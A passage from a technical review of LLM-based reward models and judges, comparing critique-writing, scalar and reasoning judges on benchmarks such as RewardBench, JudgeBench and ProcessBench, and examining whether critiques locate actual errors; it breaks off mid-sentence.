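The best evidence that critiques can add ability comes from two simple tasks, sorting words alphabetically and joining the last letters of a list of words. A program wrote the training critiques, so they had no mistakes and did not draw on a larger model's output. The verifiers trained on lists of two to four words, then judged lists of five or six. Averaged over the two tasks, success rose from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would achieve. The theorem by Li and colleagues on written steps may explain the gain, because a written check can get longer as the list does,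 while a scalar model always has the same number of layers. Few mathematics problems have a fixed checking procedure like the ones for these tasks, so a gain this large is unlikely in mathematics.

### Is it the critique or the teacher?

In most of these experiments, a stronger model wrote the training critiques. The smaller model may have improved because it learned from those critiques, not because it writes a critique before scoring.

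Ankner and colleagues partly control for this, because their scalar models also learned from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct's decisions about which answer in each pair was better. However, each decision carries at most one bit of information, while a critique can contain several paragraphs of the teacher's analysis. One could separate the effect of training on critiques from the effect of writing them by training a model on the critiques and then having it score answers without writing any. Neither Ankner and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such an experiment.

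The problem is greater in the work by Ye and colleagues, where the outside model also comments on the test answers, so the accuracy is that of two models working together. To check whether the critiques merely passed on knowledge, Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to rate the answers directly from 0 to 10. It got only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs right, or 36.9% if it wrote a critique first, and they concluded that critiques do more than transfer knowledge. But Command R+ often gave both answers the same rating, and ties counted as errors, so this was a poor test of what it knew.

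Their other results are more informative because they tried critics of different strengths. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category, including a result by Yu and colleagues, whose method is described below.

| Reward model built from | Critiques by | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B base | GPT-4 Turbo | 54.5% | 75.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B base | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 54.5% | 43.1% |
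| Command-35B base | GPT-4 Turbo | 71.8% | 85.3% |
| Command-35B base | Command R | 71.8% | 78.7% |
| Command R | GPT-4 Turbo | 90.3% | 87.1% |
| Command R | Command R+ | 90.3% | 72.8% |
| Command R | Command R | 90.3% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | The same model, filtered | 88.0% | 88.9% or 90.6% |

The largest gains came when GPT-4 Turbo wrote critiques for a much weaker model. When LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a version of that weaker model, wrote the critiques, accuracy fell below chance. Command R is a further-trained version of the Command-35B base model. Its critiques raised the base model's accuracy by 6.9 points but didn't help a reward model built from Command R itself. Even GPT-4 Turbo's critiques lowered that reward model's accuracy, and Command R+'s critiques lowered it by almost 18 points. Ye and colleagues suggest that Command R had already learned to judge well from large amounts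 of preference data. That would leave critiques little to add, but it doesn't explain so large a loss. The results suggest that much of the benefit in this design comes from knowledge that the critic has and the reward model lacks.

The generative verifiers are harder to explain in this way. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote their mathematics critiques, yet the small trained verifiers judged better than Gemini did when it was prompted for the same number of critiques, so they can't simply have copied its skill at judging. When Gemini wrote the training critiques, its prompt included a reference solution that reached the right answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded critiques with the wrong verdict. That filter alone is not enough, because a critic that guesses will be right half the time, and critiques written without the reference solution made worse training data. So some of what the verifiers learned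 came from the reference solutions, through critiques that explained which step was wrong.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, dispensed with the stronger teacher. In their method, Critic-RM, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques of each training answer, each with a rating from 1 to 10. The method keeps only the pairs in which the better answer has the higher average rating. The same model then either ranks the critiques and keeps the best two, or combines them into summaries. Finally, it learns to write critiques and to score answers, with the loss

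L(t) = λ(t) L_critique + (1 − λ(t)) L_score

Here λ stays at 1 during the first pass through the data, so the model trains only on critiques. λ then falls steadily to 0.1 during the second pass, which shifts the training toward the score. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because critique writing benefits from repeated training, while scoring layers tend to overfit.

On RewardBench overall, Critic-RM beat a scalar model built from the same language model by 3.2 points with summaries and by 4.1 with ranking. (The paper's figures of 3.7% and 4.7% are relative increases.) More than half of the gain came from the safety category. On reasoning, the gains were 0.9 and 2.6 points, or 3.6 for either version when it averaged 32 critiques. If the scalar model trained on unfiltered pairs, some of the improvement may also come from Critic-RM's filter, which removes pairs with doubtful labels. When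 Yu and colleagues retrained Critique-out-Loud on their own data, it scored 87.6% on reasoning, below the scalar model's 88.0%, and reached 89.3% with 32 critiques. Zhang and colleagues had warned that Critique-out-Loud might have trouble with reasoning problems because Ankner and colleagues did not filter its critiques for correctness.

However, RewardBench may understate the benefit of critiques for mathematics. Yu and colleagues noticed that the right and wrong solutions in its mathematics pairs marked their final answers in different formats. When they rewrote the wrong solutions to match, the scalar model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, so at least part of its score had come from the format. The two versions of Critic-RM each lost less than a point, and their lead over the scalar model grew from 1.8–3.4 points to 4.8–6.1 points. This also weakens the argument that critiques only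 reduce the amount of training data needed, because a scalar model that catches up on RewardBench may have done so by learning such cues. No stronger teacher model was involved, so this is probably the best evidence from these studies that critiques themselves make a reward model somewhat better at judging mathematics.

### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Critique-out-Loud, Critic-RM and the generative verifiers all learn to write critiques by imitating examples. Newer methods mostly use reinforcement learning, which rewards the judge for correct verdicts and lets it develop its own way of reasoning. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats models that combine critiques with a scoring layer as a special type of generative reward model. *Think Twice* (2025) separates judges that reason explicitly from those that write a critique and then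 a score.

*Generative Reward Models* (2024), which trained judges on reasoning they had written themselves, gave early signs that imitation was too weak. On pairs from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems, the original model was right 68.8% of the time. Training it to prefer its successful reasoning over its unsuccessful reasoning raised this to 90.2%, well above the result of imitating the successful reasoning alone. On RewardBench, which it had not trained on, this judge also beat the original model, which scored 76.6%. The best judge trained to answer without reasoning scored 70.8% there, and the scalar model did worse than chance.

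*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares imitation and reinforcement learning more directly, though its judges assess creative writing, so the numbers don't carry over to mathematics. The untrained judge agreed with the reference verdicts 60.0% of the time. Training it to imitate the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, a larger and stronger model, brought this to 64.7%, while reinforcement learning with feedback on its verdicts brought it to 83.2%. At every model size, judges trained to reason also beat judges trained to answer immediately, though the margin varied.

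The scoring layer is no longer necessary either. In *IRPM* (2026), the model writes a critique of a single answer and then writes the score as text. During training, it writes several critiques and scores for both the better and the worse answer in a pair. Each score is rewarded based on how it compares with the scores for the other answer, so the model learns from ordinary preference pairs, without critiques from a teacher.

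## How much does longer reasoning add?

A judge can write anything from one sentence to several thousand tokens before its verdict. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from pairs of GPT-4o answers, and it provided some of the earliest evidence on whether the extra length helps. Its main comparisons date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer judges score higher.

### One model at three effort settings

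Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o two prompts. In one, they asked only which answer was better. In the other, they told the model to write its own answer first, then analyse both candidates and choose. The second prompt raised the score from 178 to 198 of the 350 pairs (50.86% to 56.57%). Random guessing would score 25%. In mathematics the score rose from 37 to 42 of the 56 pairs, while in coding it fell from 26 to 25 of 42. The changes in mathematics and coding are both small enough to be due to chance.

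OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, scored 75.43% with the same answer-first prompt, 19 points above GPT-4o. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because o1-preview is also better at solving problems. A judge that can solve more of the questions should make fewer mistakes even if it writes no more than GPT-4o does.

The results for o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, are a cleaner test. Tan and colleagues ran it at all three of its reasoning effort settings, on the same pairs with the same prompt. The model's training is also the same at each setting, so the differences come from how much it reasons before the verdict. The table shows how many pairs it got right at each level.

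| Category | Pairs | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 97 | 96 | 104 |
| Logic and other reasoning puzzles | 98 | 68 | 85 | 88 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 47 | 48 | 49 |
| Coding | 42 | 35 | 39 | 42 |
| All | 350 | 247 (70.57%) | 268 (76.57%) | 283 (80.86%) |

More effort clearly helps overall, but of the 36 extra pairs the judge gets right, 20 are puzzles and only two are mathematics. The judge already got 84% of the mathematics pairs right at low effort, so it had less to gain there. In coding, it corrected all seven of its remaining errors at high effort and made no new ones. If more effort made no difference, all seven changes would go in the same direction about once in 64 tries.

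Even this test can't show whether a judge uses extra tokens to solve the problem properly or to check the two answers more carefully, because the score is the same either way.

### Rewarding the right verdict

General reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, mostly to solve problems. In 2025, several groups applied the same kind of training to judging. The judge reads a pair of answers with a known label and samples several judgments, each a chain of reasoning that ends in a verdict. A program extracts each verdict and compares it with the label. Training makes the judgments whose verdicts match the label more likely and the others less likely.

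The projects described here all use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each judgment with the others on the same question. If judgment i earns the reward rᵢ, its weight in the update is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a judge compares the solutions ending in 47 and 53 eight times and picks 47, the correct one, six times. With a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right verdict a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight verdicts were right or all were wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the judge would learn nothing from the pair. The reward also depends only on the verdict, so a judge that picks 47 for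 a bad reason still gets +1.

In *RM-R1*, Chen and colleagues add a term that keeps the judge close to its starting point. Training maximises

E[R] − β · D_KL(judge ‖ starting model)

where R is the reward, D_KL measures how far the judge's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving.

### Reward Reasoning Models and their direct twins

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) offers the most direct comparison of trained judges with and without reasoning. Its reasoning judges start from Qwen models already trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. DirectJudge, the second set of judges, was trained from the same starting models on the same data but gives its verdict immediately. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

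| RewardBench category | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 32B, direct | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Hard chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |

On mathematics and code, reasoning adds 10.5 points at 7B and 7.4 at 32B. In the other categories, the effect ranges from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 4.8. The 7B judge's training mixture left out the 180,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions to questions with known answers, so its gain came from training on general preference data.

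The judges also do well on PPE Correctness, which doesn't have RewardBench's difference between human and model solutions. Given a right and a wrong solution to a MATH problem, the 7B judge chose the right one 88.0% of the time and the 32B judge 94.3%. In picking the best of 32 solutions, they reached 82.0% and 89.8%, compared with 56.3% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading scalar model. The paper has no separate score for code.

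The researchers also searched the 32B judge's reasoning for words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and compared it with the reasoning of the model it started from. Signs of going back over earlier steps appeared in 63% of judgments, up from 53%, while signs of breaking the problem itself into parts fell from 17% to 8%. Keyword counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that this training moved the judge from solving toward comparing and rechecking.

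### RM-R1, which solves first

Chen and colleagues prompt their judge to first classify each question as "chat" or "reasoning". For chat, it then writes grading criteria, and for reasoning, it solves the problem itself. Three of the six versions start from ordinary Qwen2.5 models. These first learn to imitate about 8,700 judgments written by OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then go through reinforcement learning.

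The best version for mathematics and code skips the imitation stage because it starts from a Qwen model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On RM-Bench, the test that varies the style of right and wrong answers, it scored 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code. The previous best scores were 73% and 63%. Even if a tenth of the code labels are wrong, as Land and Bikel's analysis suggests, the code score still leaves considerable room for improvement.

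Chen and colleagues also trained the 32B Qwen2.5 judge on the same data to output only the verdict. This answer-only judge scored 90.9% on RewardBench, 75.4% on RM-Bench and 65.9% on RMB, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness. RM-R1 scored 91.4%, 79.1% and 73.0%. The largest gain was on RMB, the benchmark least related to mathematics and code. The answer-only judge was not trained with reinforcement learning, so some of the difference may come from the training method.

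A second set of experiments measures how each component affects the score on RewardBench's reasoning category. The original model scored 86.3%, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 94.4%. Prompting for criteria or solutions left it at 94.2%, and having the judge classify the question first brought it to 96.3%. The full method, which adds the imitation stage, scored 95.2%. In the reported results, imitation lowered the score on mathematics and code by about a point and helped elsewhere, mainly in chat, although Chen and colleagues write that it improves performance "across all axes".

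### Libra and harder problems

Both projects tested their judges mostly on problems that good models can solve. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 204 harder problems from the top difficulty level of MATH and from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Five reasoning models answered them, and the judge sees one answer at a time, without the reasoning that preceded it. Half of the 3,740 answers are right, so random guessing would score 50%.

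General models without long reasoning scored between 50.9% and 69.1% on this test, and reasoning models scored between 73.7% and 78.8%. The best scalar model, AceMath-72B-RM, scored 66.6%. Zhou and colleagues' judge, Libra-RM-32B-MATH, scored 81.7%. These comparisons are between different models, so they have the same weakness as comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o.

DeepSeek-R1's advantage over GPT-4.1, the best general model without long reasoning, lay entirely in recognising correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 rejected only 9% of the right answers, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1, but it accepted 33% of the wrong ones, compared with 30%. Zhou and colleagues picked the rating cutoff that gave each of these models its best accuracy, and a different cutoff would change the balance. But two other reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, show the same pattern. Libra's judge accepted fewer wrong answers,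 25%, and rejected 11% of the right ones.

The prompt also matters. Qwen3-32B scored 71.8% with a prompt from an earlier project and 78.1% with one that tells the judge to write its own answer before assessing the response. Nearly all of the improvement came from catching more wrong answers (68.0%, up from 56.1%). Zhou and colleagues suspect that answering first makes the judge less easily confused by the response. However, GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with the answer-first prompt (68.5% against 69.1%), and the two prompts also differ in other ways.

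Libra's training combines imitation and reinforcement learning. The judge first imitates judgments by DeepSeek-R1, but only those with the right verdict. It then trains by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for excessive length:

penalty = max[(length − expected length) / (maximum length − expected length), 0]

Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage reached 68.9%, about level with GPT-4.1. Imitation alone reached about 77%, and the two together reached 81.7%. Most of the judge's skill on hard problems thus came from imitating a strong teacher, DeepSeek-R1, but adding reinforcement learning raised its score to 2.9 points above the teacher's.

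On PPE Correctness, all three models scored higher on mathematics than on code. A second version, Libra-RM-32B, which can also compare pairs, scored 96.3% on MATH pairs but only 67.4% on the short programming tasks of MBPP-Plus. The mathematics version scored 92.8% and 70.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without long reasoning, scored 86% and 54%.

The extra accuracy also helps in training. Zhou and colleagues had several judges label a policy's answers without the answer key, then trained the policy to prefer the answers labelled correct. With labels from Libra-RM-32B-MATH, a 7-billion-parameter policy improved from 39.2% to 43.3% on the 2025 AIME problems. Labels from the less accurate judges led to smaller improvements.

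### Switching the reasoning off

Some models can either reason or answer at once, so researchers can compare the two modes without training anything. Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a switch between them. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used this switch to compare the modes on RewardBench, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. The paper also tested other ways to help a judge that doesn't reason, such as combining several of its verdicts or giving it a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the results for RewardBench's reasoning category.

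| Qwen3 judge | Reasoning off | Off, several verdicts combined | Off, with a reference answer | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 51.5% | 52.1% | 50.1% | 70.3% |
| 1.7B | 65.8% | 65.7% | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| 4B | 77.1% | 77.8% | 85.7% | 96.1% |

Reasoning adds about 20 points at every model size. It took 2.5 times the computation at 4B and 4.3 times at 0.6B. For the 4B judge, a reference answer adds less than half as much as reasoning does, and combining verdicts adds almost nothing despite taking three times the computation.

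Reasoning also made the 4B judge more consistent. On a sample of mathematics and code pairs, its verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped 96.4% of the time with reasoning and 76.4% without. Under order-swapped scoring, some of the gain from longer reasoning may therefore come from fewer contradictory verdicts between the two orders, as well as from a higher rate of correct verdicts in each order.

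*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to harder tests, running Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. On all three, the gains relative to the extra computation were largest in mathematics and coding, while judgments about safety and knowledge improved little or got worse. In the cases examined, reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps and hurt when it led the judge to consider irrelevant things.

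*JudgeBoard* (2025) tested Qwen3 judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics and found no consistent benefit from reasoning. It helped the 4B judge in algebra and the two larger ones in number theory, but lowered their performance in the other categories. The judges in *JudgeBoard* gave right-or-wrong verdicts, whereas those in Jayarao and colleagues' study compared pairs, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two results.

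Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, found that reasoning can even make small judges less accurate in mathematics. They limited the judges to either 10 tokens, enough only for a verdict, or 8,192. On three collections of mathematics problems, the short verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges that they could test both ways. Where the short verdicts were more accurate, the gain was typically 2 to 7 points.

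But these judges were given the correct answer, so they had little to work out, and a long analysis gave them more chances to go wrong. Written steps should help more when the judge doesn't have the answer. The findings by Laddha and colleagues are therefore consistent with the gains in the other studies.

### More tokens and more votes

Chen and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge at five limits on reasoning length, from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and tested it at the same limit each time. Average accuracy over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB rose with the limit. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports a similar rise on RewardBench for judges of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In that study, the researchers cut the reasoning off at the limit and asked for a verdict, so part of the rise could just reflect fewer interruptions. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using the same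 limit in training and testing.

More passes over the same answers don't always help. The judge in *Think Twice* works in two turns. In the first, it chooses a few of nine criteria, such as logical reasoning or computational precision, and notes possible problems. In the second, it rereads the answers in light of those problems. When the researchers trained versions with one to four turns, accuracy peaked at two turns on all three benchmarks and then declined. They suspect that further passes lead the judge to report errors that aren't there.

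Recent models may gain little from extra reasoning effort on easy material. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared low and default reasoning effort for judges including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on a task of classifying answers by accuracy. The judges were right 96.4% of the time at low effort and 96.5% at the default. On cases labelled ambiguous, they scored 64.5% and 64.2%, so extra effort didn't help with difficult cases either. The comparison doesn't show how the judges would do with no reasoning, because low effort can still include some.

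Voting has a limit that simple probability can explain. Suppose a judge picks the right answer to a particular pair with probability p each time, independently. The majority of k judgments, for odd k, is right with probability

P = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)^(k−j), summed over every j greater than k/2

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j judgments are right. With five votes, p = 0.7 becomes 0.84, but p = 0.3 becomes 0.16. Voting makes a judge more reliable on pairs it usually gets right and worse on pairs it usually gets wrong. As k grows, accuracy approaches the share of pairs with p above one half, and additional votes can't raise it further. A longer judgment can change p itself.

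The Reward Reasoning Models gain from votes about as this predicts.

| Task | Votes per comparison | 7B, one vote | 7B, with voting | 32B, one vote | 32B, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, reasoning | 16 | 90.0% | 93.8% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| MATH, right or wrong solution | 5 | 88.0% | 90.5% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| MATH, best of 32 solutions | 5 | 82.0% | 86.1% | 89.8% | 91.8% |
| MATH, best of 8 solutions | 8 | 88.2% | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.4% |

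The last row uses solutions from a different, stronger policy. The smaller judge benefits more in every row, and the gains are largest when the judge must find the best of 32 solutions. That task is a knockout tournament with 31 comparisons, so a single mistake can eliminate a correct solution. With five votes per comparison, one question requires 155 judgments.

Picking the best of eight solutions by knockout takes seven judgments. The most thorough method compares every pair eight times, which would take 224 judgments. It raised the 32B judge's result from 90.0% to 90.5%. The gain is small partly because no judge can pick a correct solution when all eight are wrong.

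Combining different judges didn't help much either. Laddha and colleagues formed juries of three from their five best judges and found a gain of only 0.06 points over the best single judge.

### Where scalar models keep up

*Think Twice* reports that a scalar model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, had the highest RewardBench score in its comparison, at 95.1%, while the best judge with long reasoning scored 93.8%. On RM-Bench, the same scalar model scored only 70.9%, compared with 83.9% for the best RM-R1 judge, 84.0% for the 32B Reward Reasoning Model and 85.9% for the larger of the two judges introduced in *Think Twice*.

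RewardBench's reasoning category and the MATH pairs in PPE Correctness probably measure different things, though both contain competition mathematics. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 98.1% on the first but, according to Zhou and colleagues, only 63% on the second. Libra-RM-32B scores 97.2% and 96.3%. A scalar model can score well on RewardBench by recognising human writing, so Skywork's lead there is weak evidence that it judges mathematics well.

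*Think Twice* concludes that reasoning clearly helps only judges with more than 14 billion parameters. JudgeLRM-7B, a small reasoning judge, averaged 64.3% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, while Eurus-RM-7b, a scalar model of the same size, averaged 72.3%. In Chen and colleagues' results, the better of two 7B RM-R1 judges averaged 73.9%, while the scalar Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 77.5%.

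However, these averages include chat and safety. On RM-Bench alone, the same two RM-R1 judges scored 70.2% and 72.4%, level with or slightly ahead of the Skywork model's 70.1%. The matched comparisons also show large gains from reasoning at 7B and even at 0.6B. So small judges benefit from reasoning on mathematics and code, but the benefit doesn't always make up for a weaker starting model or less suitable training data. The threshold evidently doesn't depend on size alone, since *Think Twice*'s 8B judge, built on the newer Qwen3, averaged 82.6% and beat the 70B scalar model's 78.8%.

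Scalar models are still much faster. On two H100 GPUs, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B took 0.25 seconds per judgment, while *Think Twice*'s 8B judge took 9.5 seconds and its 14B judge took 15.9. The computation figures from Jayarao and colleagues understate such delays, because a model can read a whole prompt in parallel but must generate its reasoning one token at a time.

A reward model can save time by reasoning only when it is likely to help. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues train a router to decide whether to reason about each question. The router maximises the expected share of correct verdicts while keeping average compute below a limit. Its training gives extra weight to the examples on which it does worst, in case later questions differ from the training data. Since reasoning helps most in mathematics and coding, a router like this should save most of its tokens on other kinds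 of questions.

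## Do the critiques find the actual error?

The accuracy figures so far measure only whether the verdict is right, and a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. On the counting problem, it could reject the solution ending in 53 on the false grounds that there are 34 multiples of 3, and the rejection would still count as correct. The bad reason matters if someone uses the critique to repair the solution, or if the judge later uses the same false claim to reject a correct one.

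In mathematics, the usual test of a critique is whether it identifies the first wrong step. In *FaithSieve* (2026), the judge reads a proof with numbered steps and must answer either "correct" or the number k of the earliest step that makes the proof unreliable. Binary accuracy is the share of proofs that the judge correctly labels valid or invalid, while exact accuracy also requires the right k. The right k is much harder to get by luck, since a judge that guesses at random among nine steps and "correct" finds the first error of a flawed proof only 10% of the time. Other tests compare the critique with a planted error or with the reasons that people gave, or check whether a model can use the critique to fix the answer.

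### Can a model repair the answer?

*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind. It contains about 3,800 answers by eight models to questions from 15 datasets, covering mathematics, code, common sense, symbolic puzzles and simple algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. Of these answers, 48.4% were correct. Seventeen models judged them, and 15 of those models also tried to correct the answers.

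Despite its name, the benchmark's critique score measures only the verdict. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected answers that are really wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects). Lin and colleagues compare it with random guessing, which scores 50.8%, but a judge that rejected every answer would score 68.1%, with 100% recall and 51.6% precision. Only GPT-4 clearly beat that, scoring 86.0% when its prompt included worked examples. GPT-3.5 scored at most 69.9%, and two models trained specifically to write critiques scored 61.1% and 65.3%.

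When asked to correct answers, GPT-4 raised the share that were right from 48.4% to 70.0% and GPT-3.5 raised it to 51.2%, but the average model lowered it to 46.5% because it spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones. When the models had to correct only the wrong answers, GPT-4 repaired about half of them, which raised the overall share to 74.8%. GPT-3.5 repaired a quarter and the average model 13%. These figures cover all five areas. Wrong programs were easier to repair than wrong answers to the algorithmic tasks.

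A successful repair doesn't prove that the critique found the error, since the model may have solved the problem again. GPT-4 could answer 74.3% of the questions from scratch, so many of its repairs may have been new solutions.

### Bugs planted in code

A planted error gives a more direct test, because researchers know what the critique should mention. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used this approach at OpenAI to train and test CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that comments on quoted passages of a program. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, missed other serious problems, made trivial complaints or invented bugs.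 The raters agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on its other qualities.

A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to score highly on it. When used, the system generates 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + m × number of quoted passages

A larger m produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones.

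Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. Both also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than the humans, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues show the rates only in charts but describe CriticGPT's rate of such complaints as still quite high. People who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

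In one of the paper's examples, CriticGPT found a real error but also exaggerated a minor point. The program should open only files inside the folder "/safedir", and it checks whether the file's path begins with those characters. CriticGPT correctly objected that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also criticised the program for opening files only for reading, which hardly matters here.

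The paper gives figures for a related test on ChatGPT training data, most of which was not code. CriticGPT reviewed answers that a first rater had called flawless, and people checked the ones in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, they confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In the other cases, the reported problem was invented or not serious enough to change the rating much.

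McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers only to decide whether a program contained a planted bug. Among the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A model that writes a critique can therefore find an error even when a similar model gives the wrong verdict.

In an experiment by McAleese and colleagues, contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two programs for a hard competition problem passed its tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the comparison was lopsided, because ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a passing program while the critic wrote only one critique of each program.

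Planted bugs also differ from the mistakes that models make on their own. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) applies the method to mathematics, using errors that people inserted into solutions from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. These errors are less natural, but their type and severity can be controlled.

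### Finding the first wrong step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately, and most such models output only a number. In *R-PRM*, She, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one to analyse each step before judging it, including where the step's data come from, whether it fits the earlier steps and whether the calculation is right. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write training analyses for steps from PRM800K, which people had already labelled. They first trained the model to imitate the analyses whose verdict matched the label, then to prefer such analyses to ones with the wrong verdict.

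ProcessBench contains 3,400 mathematics solutions in which experts marked the earliest error, if there was one. A model's score is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often it finds the first error in a flawed solution, and how often it accepts a flawless one. R-PRM scored 70.4, compared with 58.5 for a direct-scoring model of the same size trained on the same human labels, but it also raised more false alarms. On problems from Omni-MATH, one of the harder sources, R-PRM found the first error in 55.5% of flawed solutions, versus 29.8% for the direct-scoring model, but accepted only 65.6% of flawless ones, versus 86.1%. Another direct-scoring model, trained on 1.8 million examples, scored 73.5 overall, so this kind of model could make up the difference with enough data.

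In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a judge, ThinkPRM, with far fewer labels. They took a model that already reasons at length and trained it to imitate 1,000 written checks, which contain about 8,000 step labels. ThinkPRM beat direct-scoring models trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. Although it was trained only on mathematics, it also beat them by 4.5 points at choosing among programs on a sample of LiveCodeBench problems.

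Khalifa and colleagues trained their judge only on checks whose verdict on every step matched the human label. For comparison, they trained a second judge on checks that only had to be right about the solution as a whole. The second judge had 128,000 checks to learn from, compared with 65,000 for the first, but it was substantially worse at guiding a search for correct solutions. Many of the extra checks it learned from must have reached the right verdict on the solution through wrong judgments about the steps.

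After ThinkPRM marks one step wrong, it is more likely to mark later steps wrong too. A verdict on the whole solution would hide this weakness.

### One judge or several

A judge asked to look for every kind of mistake at once can do badly. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses problems such as finding the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. A program can check the answer, which is 2, but a solution can get 2 just by trying a = b = 1, which doesn't prove that the inequality holds for other values.

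A single judge that assessed whole solutions agreed poorly with human labels on 80 examples. Sheng and colleagues replaced it with five judges, each answering its own question.

| What the judge checks | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 100% | 1.00 |
| Does the solution generalise from a few examples? | 91% | 0.91 |
| Does it skip steps that need justification? | 96% | 0.96 |
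| Does it use rounded numbers where exact ones are needed? | 96% | 0.96 |
| Are the calculations wrong? | 71% | 0.80 |

The average F1 of 0.93 includes the final-answer judge, which doesn't examine any steps. The four step judges average 0.91. Errors can also add up, because a solution must pass all five judges. If the errors were independent, all five judges would be right on about 60% of solutions. The overall verdict would be right more often, since a solution with two flaws still fails if only one of them is missed.

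These judges marked most solutions with correct answers as unsound. Grok 3 mini gave the right final answer to 71.5% of the test problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions also passed the step judges. Across all the models tested, 85% of solutions had a logical gap and 60% generalised from examples. The judges for these two flaws are too accurate for their errors to explain most of the drop.

If a judge rejects an unsound solution with the right final answer, a benchmark that labels solutions only by their final answers counts the rejection as a mistake.

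### Olympiad and research proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on mistakes that strong models make naturally. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, and mathematics experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. A step counts as wrong if it lacks justification or depends on an earlier mistake.

The judges label every step, and Pandit and colleagues derive two results from the labels: whether the whole solution is correct, and which step is the first wrong one. If a is the accuracy on flawless solutions and b the accuracy on flawed ones, they report

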